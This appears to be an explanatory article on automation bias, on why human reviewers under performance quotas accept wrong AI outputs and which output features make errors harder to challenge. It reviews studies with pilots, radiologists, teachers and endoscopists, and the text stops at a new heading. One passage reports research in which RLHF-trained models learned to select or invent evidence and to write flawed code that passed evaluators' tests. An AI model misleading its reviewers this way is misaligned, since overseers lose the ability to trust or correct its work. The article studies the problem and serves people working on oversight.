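# Automation bias and deference to AI output by workers under performance evaluation

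## What is automation bias, and how is it measured?

An insurance company uses an AI system to draft decisions on claims. An examiner compares each draft with the claimant's file and then approves, edits or rejects it. The company expects the examiner to make 100 decisions in an eight-hour shift, which leaves just under five minutes for each. One draft refuses a claim because a receipt is missing. The receipt is on page nine of the file, but the examiner approves the refusal without reading that far.

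Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking other available evidence. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka were using the term by 1996, in research that began with pilots and cockpit automation. It now covers any reviewer, meaning any worker who can accept, change or reject an AI output before it takes effect. When evaluating reviewers' performance, an employer may measure how many items they complete in a given time, how often they use the AI, or how often they agree with it. Each of these measures changes what reviewers stand to gain or lose by checking the evidence themselves.

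### The errors and their names

Approving the refusal was a commission error, which means acting on a wrong output although better evidence was available. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. An examiner makes one if the insurer's AI does not flag a forged invoice and the examiner approves a claim they would have checked closely after a warning. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an early demonstration of the commission error from 1992. In a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75% of them did so, compared with 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist.

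Complacency, a related term, describes a reviewer's habit of checking an automated process too little. The habit does no visible harm until the system fails.

Over-reliance means accepting wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting correct output. A reviewer overrides the output by changing or rejecting it, and can err by doing so too rarely or too often. For example, a claims examiner costs the insurer money whether they approve a wrong payment (over-reliance) or reverse a correct refusal (under-reliance).

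The quota raises a difficulty with the definition. Jovchevski and colleagues hold that a person shows automation bias only if contrary evidence was within reach, and that errors forced by an unreasonable workload may fall outside the concept. Their example is Lavender, an AI system the Israeli military used to draw up lists of targets in Gaza. Analysts reportedly approved its output within seconds. If the analysts had no time to verify it, Jovchevski and colleagues argue, the resulting deaths come from wrongful use of the system rather than from automation bias. The insurance examiner is a milder case. The receipt was in the file, but whether it was within reach in five minutes depends on how thick the file was and who set the target.

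### Not looking, and looking without seeing

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, a reviewer follows a wrong output without consulting the evidence against it, which they regard as negligence. In the strong form, the reviewer knows of that evidence and follows the output anyway, which they regard as deference. Both forms end with the reviewer approving a wrong output, so an observer who sees only the approval can't tell them apart.

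In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) paid 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a part failed, 42 of the students received a diagnosis from an automated aid, and the other 14 worked it out alone. The readings that would confirm or refute a diagnosis stayed hidden until a student clicked on them, and the software logged every click. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid named the wrong fault. Eighteen of the 42 students accepted the wrong diagnosis, whereas 13 of the 14 without an aid identified the same fault correctly.

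Of those 18 students, 7 had not opened all the readings they needed. The other 11 had opened every one and still followed the aid. This looks like the strong form if judged by clicks alone, but the timing suggested something else. Students who caught the mistake had slowed down over the contradictory readings, while those who missed it went through them at the same pace as when the aid was right.

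In a second experiment, with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had followed the aid. Six had not checked everything. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had just looked at; three remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it was far below normal. Only one of the 11 knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis, and that student could give no clear reason for following it.

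Eleven people is a small sample, and the engineering students had no supervisor to please in the laboratory, so the experiment can't show how common knowing deference is at work. It does bear on how far to trust an audit trail, since a log showing that the examiner opened page nine is weak evidence that the examiner took in the receipt.

### The flight simulation

In *Automation*, the final report of a project funded by NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka tested whether people with an automated aid make mistakes that they would not have made without one. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. Their main task was to keep a moving target centred with a joystick. They also had to press the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge entered its red zone, which happened 100 times in all. Half the students also had an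 automated monitoring aid, a message panel that announced these events and showed them what to do.

The aid was silent on six of the 100 events and gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted on six others. Skitka put its reliability at 94% for each type of failure, so it handled 88 events correctly overall. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. If anything, they underestimated the aid, guessing afterwards that it had been right about 81 or 82% of the time.

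| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, of 6 | 3.92 | (no directives) |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The first row matters most for the definition. Both groups faced the same six events on the same instruments with no prompt, so general inattention cannot explain the gap. The count is lenient, because Skitka scored any button press, even a wrong one, as noticing the event. Nearly a quarter of the aided students followed all six wrong directives, and only one student followed none.

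Yet the aided group scored higher overall. With the aid, students gave about 11.2 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly, about 2.3 fewer on the events it missed, and 3.9 fewer on those where it gave wrong directions, for a net gain of five. A student who always followed the aid would have scored 88, so the aided students' own vigilance added less than one point to the aid's performance.

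Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does, and a score out of 100 counts all errors equally. If the six silent events had been the dangerous ones, a better total would offer little reassurance. The participants were also students earning course credit, with no pay or job at risk. In a 2000 experiment, the same research group introduced accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's performance.

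### Planted errors and changed minds

Skitka's team could count errors because they had planted them and knew the right answer to each. An employer can do the same with seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real items to test whether reviewers catch them. This method gives a clear error rate, but only for the kinds of mistakes that someone thought to plant.

Most recent experiments add a step. The participant answers alone, then sees the AI's answer, then may revise. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI when they should, and 20 of them used this sequence. The informative cases are those in which the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right:

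| First answer | AI's advice | Participant switches | Participant keeps first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correct reliance on the AI | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a participant's first answer matches the AI's advice, researchers cannot infer reliance, because the participant might have ignored the AI completely.

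Each row of the table yields a percentage. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the AI offers the right one. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that people keep when the AI offers a wrong one. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports 64.3% relative AI reliance and 64.6% relative self-reliance for physicians who used a language model. The physicians rejected good advice and followed bad advice a little over a third of the time each, although the self-reliance figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval 51% to 78%).

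Published rates of automation bias are often far lower than that, and much of the difference comes from the choice of denominator. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged tissue samples against a 25% threshold with AI advice. They abandoned a right answer for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. But they changed their minds to match the AI only 67 times, so 57% of those changes were for the worse. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a trial of AI support for lung pathology, reported harm from adopting a wrong AI output in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%, compared with 477 in which a wrong diagnosis became right. That is a strong result for the system as a whole, but much weaker evidence that the pathologists were vigilant, because a very accurate AI would produce a very low rate even if they accepted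 all of its mistakes.

People can also fail to use good AI advice more often than they are misled by bad advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions alongside AI systems missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from the AI's help, and were misled in 1.7% of the cases in which they had first been right. A study that planted only wrong advice would have measured how often teams were misled, but not how often they missed useful help.

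Outside the laboratory, the two-step procedure uses up the time that the AI was meant to save, because the reviewer has to do the work before seeing the AI's version. When the AI's draft is on the screen from the start, as it is for the insurance examiner, there is no first answer to compare. The participants in these experiments are also rarely professional reviewers. Raees and Papangelis found lay participants or crowd workers in 20 of their 22 studies.

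### What an acceptance rate leaves out

Employers usually have a simpler measure, the acceptance rate, which is the share of AI outputs that a reviewer accepts, whether those outputs are right or wrong. Calculating it requires no answer key and no second step, but it doesn't show whether the reviewer was right.

Suppose an AI system processes 1,000 items and gets 50 wrong, so its output is 95% accurate before review. Reviewer A overrides 20 wrong outputs and corrects each one. Reviewer B overrides 80 outputs, correcting 40 wrong ones but also making 40 correct ones wrong.

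| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 98% | 92% |
| AI errors corrected | 20 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Right outputs spoiled | 0 of 950 | 40 of 950 |
| Errors in the final work | 30 | 50 |
| Final accuracy | 97% | 95% |

A improved on the AI's accuracy and B left it unchanged, although a manager worried about rubber-stamping would suspect A, who accepted nearly everything. A high acceptance rate doesn't show that a reviewer is doing well, either. A third reviewer who overrode 20 correct AI outputs and accepted the rest would match A's 98% acceptance rate but finish at 93% accuracy. If every override either corrects a wrong output or replaces a correct one with an error, accuracy rises only when more than half of the overrides are of wrong outputs, and the acceptance rate doesn't measure that proportion. Override rates from real workplaces need the same caution.

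Which reviewer is better also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. B caught twice as many of the AI's errors as A, leaving 20 fewer uncorrected, but spoiled 40 outputs. B is therefore the better choice if a missed error does more than twice as much harm as a spoiled output. This may be the case with medical scans, if a missed tumour does far more harm than a needless second test.

These calculations assume that each output is either right or wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that this assumption fails for large language models. A drafted letter can have correct facts but faulty reasoning, and a user may shape it over several rounds of prompting without accepting it at any single point. The researchers suggest planting errors in controlled studies, recording whether users open the sources,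 and measuring edit distance, which is roughly how much of the text the user changed. Edit distance alone has a weakness similar to the acceptance rate's, because an examiner who rewrites the greeting of a refusal letter scores higher than one who changes "refused" to "approved".

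## Why do people accept wrong advice that they could have caught?

The insurance examiner who approved the wrong refusal had the receipt in the file. They may have been thinking about the next claim, or seen no reason to look for evidence against the draft. They may have read the receipt on page nine but given it too little weight, perhaps because they believed the AI judged claims better than they did. Or they may have felt that the decision was now the system's responsibility. The insurer needs to know which of these happened, because making the receipt easier to find won't help an examiner who read it and deferred anyway.

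### Attention

Perhaps an aid frees people to concentrate on other work. The flight simulation allows a partial check. If the aided students missed more events because they moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have kept the moving target better centred. Skitka found no significant difference in tracking, and the two groups reported similar difficulty and effort. The aided students seem to have watched the gauges less without steering better.

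That doesn't rule out a shift of attention in the workplace, because the students had one other task, whereas an examiner with a quota always has another claim to process.

### Failing to look, or discounting what one sees

Discounting means seeing contrary evidence but giving it too little weight. In three studies, Skitka tried to separate discounting from failure to look by giving students a scenario in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, and telling them how reliable each source was. Because the students already had the contrary evidence, a preference for the computer would point to discounting. If the preference disappeared, failure to look would better explain the errors in the flight simulation.

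In one scenario, 70 students imagined hearing a bang and smelling smoke while flying a two-engined aircraft. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning that engine off, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student chose which engine to turn off in 18 versions of the scenario, which varied the stated reliability of the two sources and the distance to the nearest airport. In one version, the computer was right 50% of the time and the gauges 80%. Skitka scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges, so an average of zero would mean no overall preference. The average was 0.01, and most students followed whichever source was more reliable.

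The averages were similar in the other scenarios, at −0.01 among 69 students who imagined a warning about their car's engine and 0.04 among 61 who imagined supervising a nuclear reactor. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they fail to look for other evidence.

The scenarios are weaker evidence against discounting than that conclusion implies. Skitka stated each source's reliability as a number, so much of the problem was comparing two percentages. Reviewers usually have to judge for themselves how far to trust each source, and that judgment could be biased. The averages also hide individual leanings. In the aircraft scenario, scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, so some students tended to favour the gauges and others the computer.

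The two explanations also do not cover every case. Some students in the experiments by Manzey and colleagues looked at the contradictory readings without taking them in, so they could not have discounted them.

The scenarios also showed that students often preferred acting to not acting, whether the computer or the instruments called for it. This may explain why some students obeyed the aid in the flight simulation, where its wrong directives always called for an action, while the instruments generally implied doing nothing or doing something else. Skitka tested this by varying which source raised the alarm. In the reactor scenario, students leaned towards the computer when it called for a shutdown (an average of 0.36) and towards the gauges when those indicated a fault (−0.38). The preference was stronger when ignoring a real fault could release radioactivity. In the car scenario, students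 preferred to pull over in a safe neighbourhood but had no such preference in a dangerous one.

Some commission errors may therefore come from a willingness to act on any warning, whatever its source. This can't explain omission errors, where there is no warning to act on.

### When silence reassures: the mammogram study

When an aid doesn't flag something people have already noticed, that can also change how they interpret it. The best-known evidence comes from breast screening in the early 2000s. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays). That software is now outdated, and its error rates don't apply to current systems.

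Twenty professional film readers examined mammograms from 60 women, using software that marks possible cancers, and decided whom to recall for further tests. All of the readers had used the software in an earlier trial. Thirty of the women had cancer. The researchers chose cases because the software did badly on them. It marked the cancer correctly in 10 of these 30 cases, marked only the wrong places in 11, and marked nothing in 9. The readers found so few of the cancers that the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge the same films without the software.

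| Share of decisions that were correct | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers with marks only in the wrong places | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers left unmarked | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy cases with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy cases without marks | 94% | 88% |

The detection rate for the unmarked cancers was 46% without the software and 21% with it. Some of these cancers were probably impossible to see. After six senior readers reviewed the films, the researchers excluded six cancers, four of them unmarked, and the rates became 54% and 33%. The difference was still statistically significant, but only five unmarked cancers were left.

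The effect may be smaller than the 25-point difference on unmarked cancers. Readers with the software also did nine percentage points worse on the cancers it had marked correctly, where its output could not have misled them. That difference was not statistically significant, but these readers also recalled fewer healthy women, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. If nine points is a fair measure of the general difference between the groups, the software's failure to mark the cancers accounts for about 16 of the 25 points.

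Alberdi and colleagues suggested two ways in which the absence of software marks might have misled readers. Readers may have searched unmarked films less carefully, or they may have noticed an ambiguous feature and decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. They were told to study the films before looking at the software's output. If they did, the second explanation is more likely, but either could lead to the same decision not to recall a woman.

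The earlier trial adds some support for the idea of reassurance. In that trial, 50 readers judged cases both with and without the software, which had no significant effect on their average accuracy. Alberdi's team reanalysed the decisions and found that when readers were unsure about a healthy woman, seeing the software's output moved them closer to the correct decision not to recall her. A reader who is reassured when the software flags nothing will do better on doubtful healthy cases and worse on cancers that the software misses. A later analysis, described by the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope, also found both helpful and harmful effects, which depended on the reader's ability and the difficulty of the case.

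Readers had some reason to trust the software when it flagged nothing. In the earlier trial it had missed only about 30% of the cancers, compared with two-thirds in the new set. Nobody warned them of the change, and four of the ten who completed a questionnaire afterwards thought the software had missed the same proportion as before.

### Believing that the machine judges better

In Skitka's questionnaire, which the aided students answered after the flight simulation, trust in the aid correlated with error. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid had made them accurate tended to miss more events when it was silent (a correlation of 0.44) and to follow more wrong directives (0.59). Those who thought it had given more wrong directives followed fewer of them (−0.44). But only 39 students supplied these data, and because they answered after the task, someone who had followed the aid throughout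 might have praised it for that reason. A better test would keep the advice the same and change only its apparent source.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) ran such a test with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. For 677 teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposal was too harsh. For the other 662, only one answer was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the proposal was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system had proposed the mark. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

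| Average distance from the fair mark, in points | Colleague's label | AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed mark too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Proposed mark too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the proposal was too harsh, the remaining error was 22% larger under the AI label after adjusting for differences between the teachers, and about 14% larger in the plain averages. When the proposal was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, Goulas and colleagues did find, in a combined analysis, that the label's effect depended on the direction of the error.

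The label was also a fairly small part of the problem, because most of the error in the teachers' final marks would have been there whoever had proposed the mark. The proposed marks were three points away from the fair ones, and teachers who thought that a colleague had been too harsh still gave final marks that were 1.38 points away on average.

The teachers had the list of correct and incorrect answers in front of them, so a failure to look for evidence is a less plausible explanation here than in the flight simulation. The result suggests that people sometimes give evidence less weight when it contradicts a machine, contrary to Skitka's conclusion from the scenarios. One difference is that nobody told the teachers how reliable the grader was. Another is that little depended on their answers. Completing the survey earned a €0.50 donation to charity, and some teachers may have skimmed the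 list.

After giving their marks, the teachers rated the original grader's ability, responsibility, fairness and intentions, and how well they understood its reasoning. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. For harsh marks, perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for about 47%. These shares overlap, so they can't be added. The researchers called this evidence suggestive because they had not varied the teachers' perceptions independently of the label.

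Teachers on average rated the AI's ability below the colleague's, even for harsh marks. This also conflicts with the researchers' argument that the AI label made the harsh grader seem more competent and that teachers therefore deferred to it. If the label lowered perceived ability, the positive 73% would mean that teachers with a *lower* opinion of the grader left larger errors, which is the opposite of deferring to a competent machine. The statistical adjustments may have reversed the comparison, but the averages don't support this explanation. Megalokonomou acknowledged the tension in an interview with Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, saying that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant".

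The experiment is therefore good evidence that an AI label can make people correct a harsh mark less, but it does little to explain why. The effect was clearest among teachers under 51 and those most confident with technology. Although the differences between groups were uncertain, they give no reason to expect that familiarity with technology protects reviewers.

### Feeling that responsibility has passed to the machine

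A reviewer may doubt that the AI is better and still feel that checking is no longer their job. In Skitka's questionnaire, agreement that the aid let students "off-load responsibility" correlated with commission errors at 0.66, the highest of any attitude in the survey, and with omission errors at 0.44. These figures have the same weakness as the ones for trust, because students who had obeyed a wrong directive had a motive to say afterwards that the aid was responsible for the decision.

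Another of Skitka's experiments provides indirect evidence. It compared 48 students who flew the simulation alone with 48 pairs who shared responsibility for watching the instruments. The pairs made no fewer errors of either kind, although two people should catch more events than one if their lapses of attention are independent. People often put in less effort when they share a task, and the students may have relied on each other as well as on the aid. But each co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve, so divided attention could also explain the result.

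The questionnaire and the crew experiment show only that errors and a sense of reduced responsibility tend to occur together. Skitka's group tested the connection more directly in its 2000 accountability experiment by changing what people expected to answer for.

### Does long use erode the skill needed to disagree?

In the cases so far, the reviewer could recognise the mistake. That ability might decline after months of working with an AI system. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for polyps in the bowel, growths that can develop into cancer. AI software can mark possible polyps on the screen during the procedure. Researchers have measured how well doctors find polyps with the software off, which doesn't show how often they overrule it. But a doctor who has become worse at finding polyps unaided is less likely to spot one that the AI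 has missed.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy. They compared 795 colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 performed without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

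Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and speculated that over-reliance was part of the cause. The decline appeared in every centre, but The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, reported that its size varied greatly between them. Because the researchers did not assign patients at random, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation, other trends over time and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations. For example, if doctors had started to use the AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, they would have found fewer in the unassisted procedures even if their skill had not declined. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but that adjustment addresses only part of the concern. Published replies to the study include letters from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), under the same title, and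 from Levartovsky and Kopylov.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

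| Colonoscopies with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the AI. After the AI was removed, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. Individually, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

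For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI phase were 0.93 times the odds before it (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The corresponding Polish estimate was 0.69, so the Norwegian data are hard to reconcile with a lasting decline that large but are consistent with a smaller one. They are also a weak test of what happens to doctors who come to depend on the AI, because the experienced group found no more polyps with it and may never have relied on it. The less experienced group did benefit, but three of its seven members performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, and the whole group was still gaining practice, which could have masked a decline.

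The Polish study also measured doctors' unassisted work while they were still using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegian study measured it after doctors had stopped using AI altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may fade once the AI is gone. They also cite an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues, in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the software was on. If doctors keep looking that narrowly when they work without AI, their detection could fall without any loss of knowledge. That would be a problem of attention, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

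Okumura and colleagues, whose study Pedersen's team also discusses, likewise found that doctors' unassisted detection did not decline after AI was introduced. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved faster. But the study ran for three years, so ordinary gains in experience could have hidden a loss caused by the AI.

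## Which features of an AI's output make it harder to challenge?

The insurer's AI could present the same mistake in several forms. Its draft might read "refuse", "no receipt found", or "no receipt found, 60% confident", or it might be three fluent paragraphs on the policy's documentation rules. The receipt is on page nine in every case, but the wording affects whether the examiner looks for it.

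### Recommendations and reports

Researchers studied whether an aid should report the situation or tell the user how to respond long before language models, mostly with pilots and military tasks. In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Ice on the wing and ice on the tail call for nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who misjudges where it is can make things worse. Nine pilots had a display that reported the location of the ice, nine had one that gave instructions for responding to it, and nine had no aid. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, both groups did worse than the pilots without an aid, particularly the group whose display gave instructions.

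Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar pattern in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, where 18 participants matched friendly units to enemy targets. Accuracy was 89% without an aid and 70% when an aid gave wrong advice. When the aids were fairly reliable overall, errors by those that recommended a choice lowered accuracy more than errors by the one that only supplied information. When the aids were less reliable, errors by both kinds lowered accuracy.

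A likely reason is that a recommendation leaves out the step of working out a response. A pilot who knows only where the ice is must still do this, and may notice in the process that the aircraft's behavior doesn't match the display. Similarly, an examiner can check "no receipt found" by opening the file, whereas "refuse" doesn't show which fact the decision depends on.

Displaying the aid's confidence in each case also reduced the harm. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 flight instructors an aid for handling in-flight icing. Half knew only how reliable it was overall. The other half also saw a continually updated measure of its confidence. The second group had fewer ice-related stalls and was more likely to reverse an initial response that wasn't working. Pilots can't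 tell from an overall reliability figure whether to trust the aid at a given moment.

### Confident wording

A language model's answer usually comes without a measure of its reliability. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports that publicly available models rarely expressed uncertainty, even when their answers were wrong. When the models were prompted to state their confidence, an average of 47% of their confident answers were wrong. People in the paper's experiments relied heavily on the models' answers whether or not the wording expressed certainty, so a plain statement seems to affect reliance much as a confident one does.

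Current models make far fewer mistakes than earlier ones, but better accuracy doesn't remove one cause of their confident wording. Developers train models partly on human ratings of alternative answers, and researchers found that raters in the datasets they examined tended to mark down text that expressed uncertainty.

Confident prose can also hide how unstable an answer is. *Unstable Intelligence* (2025), which tested models on hypotheses from marketing and management journals, warns that asking the same question again can often produce a different answer, in many cases the opposite one. A reviewer who sees only one draft recommending denial of a claim cannot tell that the next might have recommended approval.

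Wording that expresses doubt can make people less likely to accept an AI's answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions and showed some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When those answers opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with them less and answered more questions correctly. An exploratory analysis suggested that accuracy improved because people relied less on wrong AI answers, although some over-reliance remained. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Opening an AI draft with "it may be unclear whether" may therefore do little to reduce over-reliance.

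### When should an AI express doubt?

A hedge, a phrase that signals doubt, helps a reviewer choose which answers to check only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. If developers added a hedge to every answer, it would not help reviewers make that choice.

Suppose the insurer's AI drafts 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. If it hedges on every draft, 5% of the hedged drafts are wrong, the same as the overall rate, so an examiner loses nothing by ignoring the hedge. If it hedges on none, the 50 errors look exactly like the 950 correct decisions. But if it hedges on 100 drafts and 40 of those are wrong, the error rate is 40% among the hedged drafts and about 1% among the other 900. On a day with 100 decisions, the examiner could then spend 15 minutes on each of the ten hedged drafts and still have nearly four minutes for each of the rest.

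This is a large improvement, but it creates two risks. Ten errors remain among the 900 drafts without a hedge, and the examiner now has a reason to check those less carefully, as the film readers may have done when the mammogram software marked nothing. The examiner may also trust the hedged drafts too little. Sixty of them are correct, so an examiner who reverses every hedged decision instead of opening the file would fix 40 errors and create 60.

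The example also shows why calibration, the usual standard for stated confidence, isn't enough. A system is calibrated if the answers it labels 80% certain are right 80% of the time. In the example, labelling every draft "95% certain" would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the examiner decide which drafts to check. The examiner needs a system that also has discrimination, meaning that it gives higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones.

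In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025), participants read language models' answers with explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. With the models' default explanations, people overestimated the models' accuracy, and their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal probabilities did. When the researchers reworded the explanations to express a level of certainty that matched those probabilities, people's estimates became more accurate on average and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

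So a model can contain useful information about its own errors that its ordinary prose leaves out. The participants were only estimating accuracy, however, not making decisions they had to sign off on. An earlier experiment suggests that knowing how reliable an AI's answer is doesn't always lead to better decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict strangers' incomes with an AI's help. Showing the AI's confidence in each case led people to trust it more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, but their decisions became no more accurate. The researchers suggested that people also need knowledge the AI lacks. Without a better way of making a prediction, someone who knows the AI's answer is doubtful can still only guess.

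The insurance examiner is better placed to check the AI's output, because the file contains the answer. Confidence displays should help most in this kind of work, where a warning prompts the reviewer to check evidence that can settle the question.

### Do explanations expose errors or sell them?

Experiments have mostly found that explanations make people more willing to agree with an AI, even though bad reasoning should be easier to spot when it is written out. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on tasks that included law-school admission questions, using AI systems about as accurate as the participants. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve the combined accuracy of person and AI.

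Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found the same result with language models. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a model's responses. Adding an explanation increased reliance on both correct and incorrect responses. People relied less on incorrect responses when these included links to sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. The effect of contradictions is somewhat encouraging, because it shows that people were reading the explanations and could use a visible flaw. But fluent models produce fewer visible flaws, and a coherent explanation of a wrong answer gives readers no inconsistency to notice.

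Presenting the case against an answer as well as the case for it may make the answer easier to challenge. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) reports a fact-checking experiment with 80 crowd workers. People who read a model's explanations worked faster than people who used a search engine and were about as accurate overall, but they over-relied on explanations that were wrong. Showing people arguments on both sides reduced this over-reliance, though they still did not significantly outperform those who only searched.

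Length alone can make an AI's output harder to challenge. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra text did not make it more accurate. Longer output also takes more time to check, which matters to a reviewer with a quota. If verifying one factual statement takes a minute, a reviewer with five minutes can check all of a draft that rests on four statements, but only a quarter of one that rests on twenty.

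Training can unintentionally make a model's errors harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people rate highly. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, which is close to the insurance examiner's time limit. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but it raised the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming problems. The trained model had become better at selecting or inventing evidence for its answers about the texts, and it wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' tests despite containing errors. The models were small, and the result doesn't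 establish how often this happens in commercial systems.

Experiments on political persuasion suggest that the amount of information in an AI's output may also make it harder to challenge. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers, championship debaters and other human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive than the experts, even after the experts had practised against them. Coached experts matched an AI only when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length. The researchers concluded that the AI systems' advantage came from supplying more information faster.

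Changing someone's view of a policy is different from getting a false statement past a reviewer, because most policy questions have no established correct answer. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also argues that these laboratory effects have not appeared in the real world. That is a reason to be cautious about election forecasts, but it is less reassuring about review work, because an examiner has to read the AI's messages and a voter can ignore them.

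Reviewers may also misjudge what has influenced them. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) examined extended conversations with a language model, and logical argument was among the model's most common strategies. Among participants who changed their opinion, logical argument had a 50% stance-change rate, but users rated it persuasive only 34% of the time. These figures cover only participants who changed their opinion, so they can't show how often logical argument works.

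### Arguing with the model

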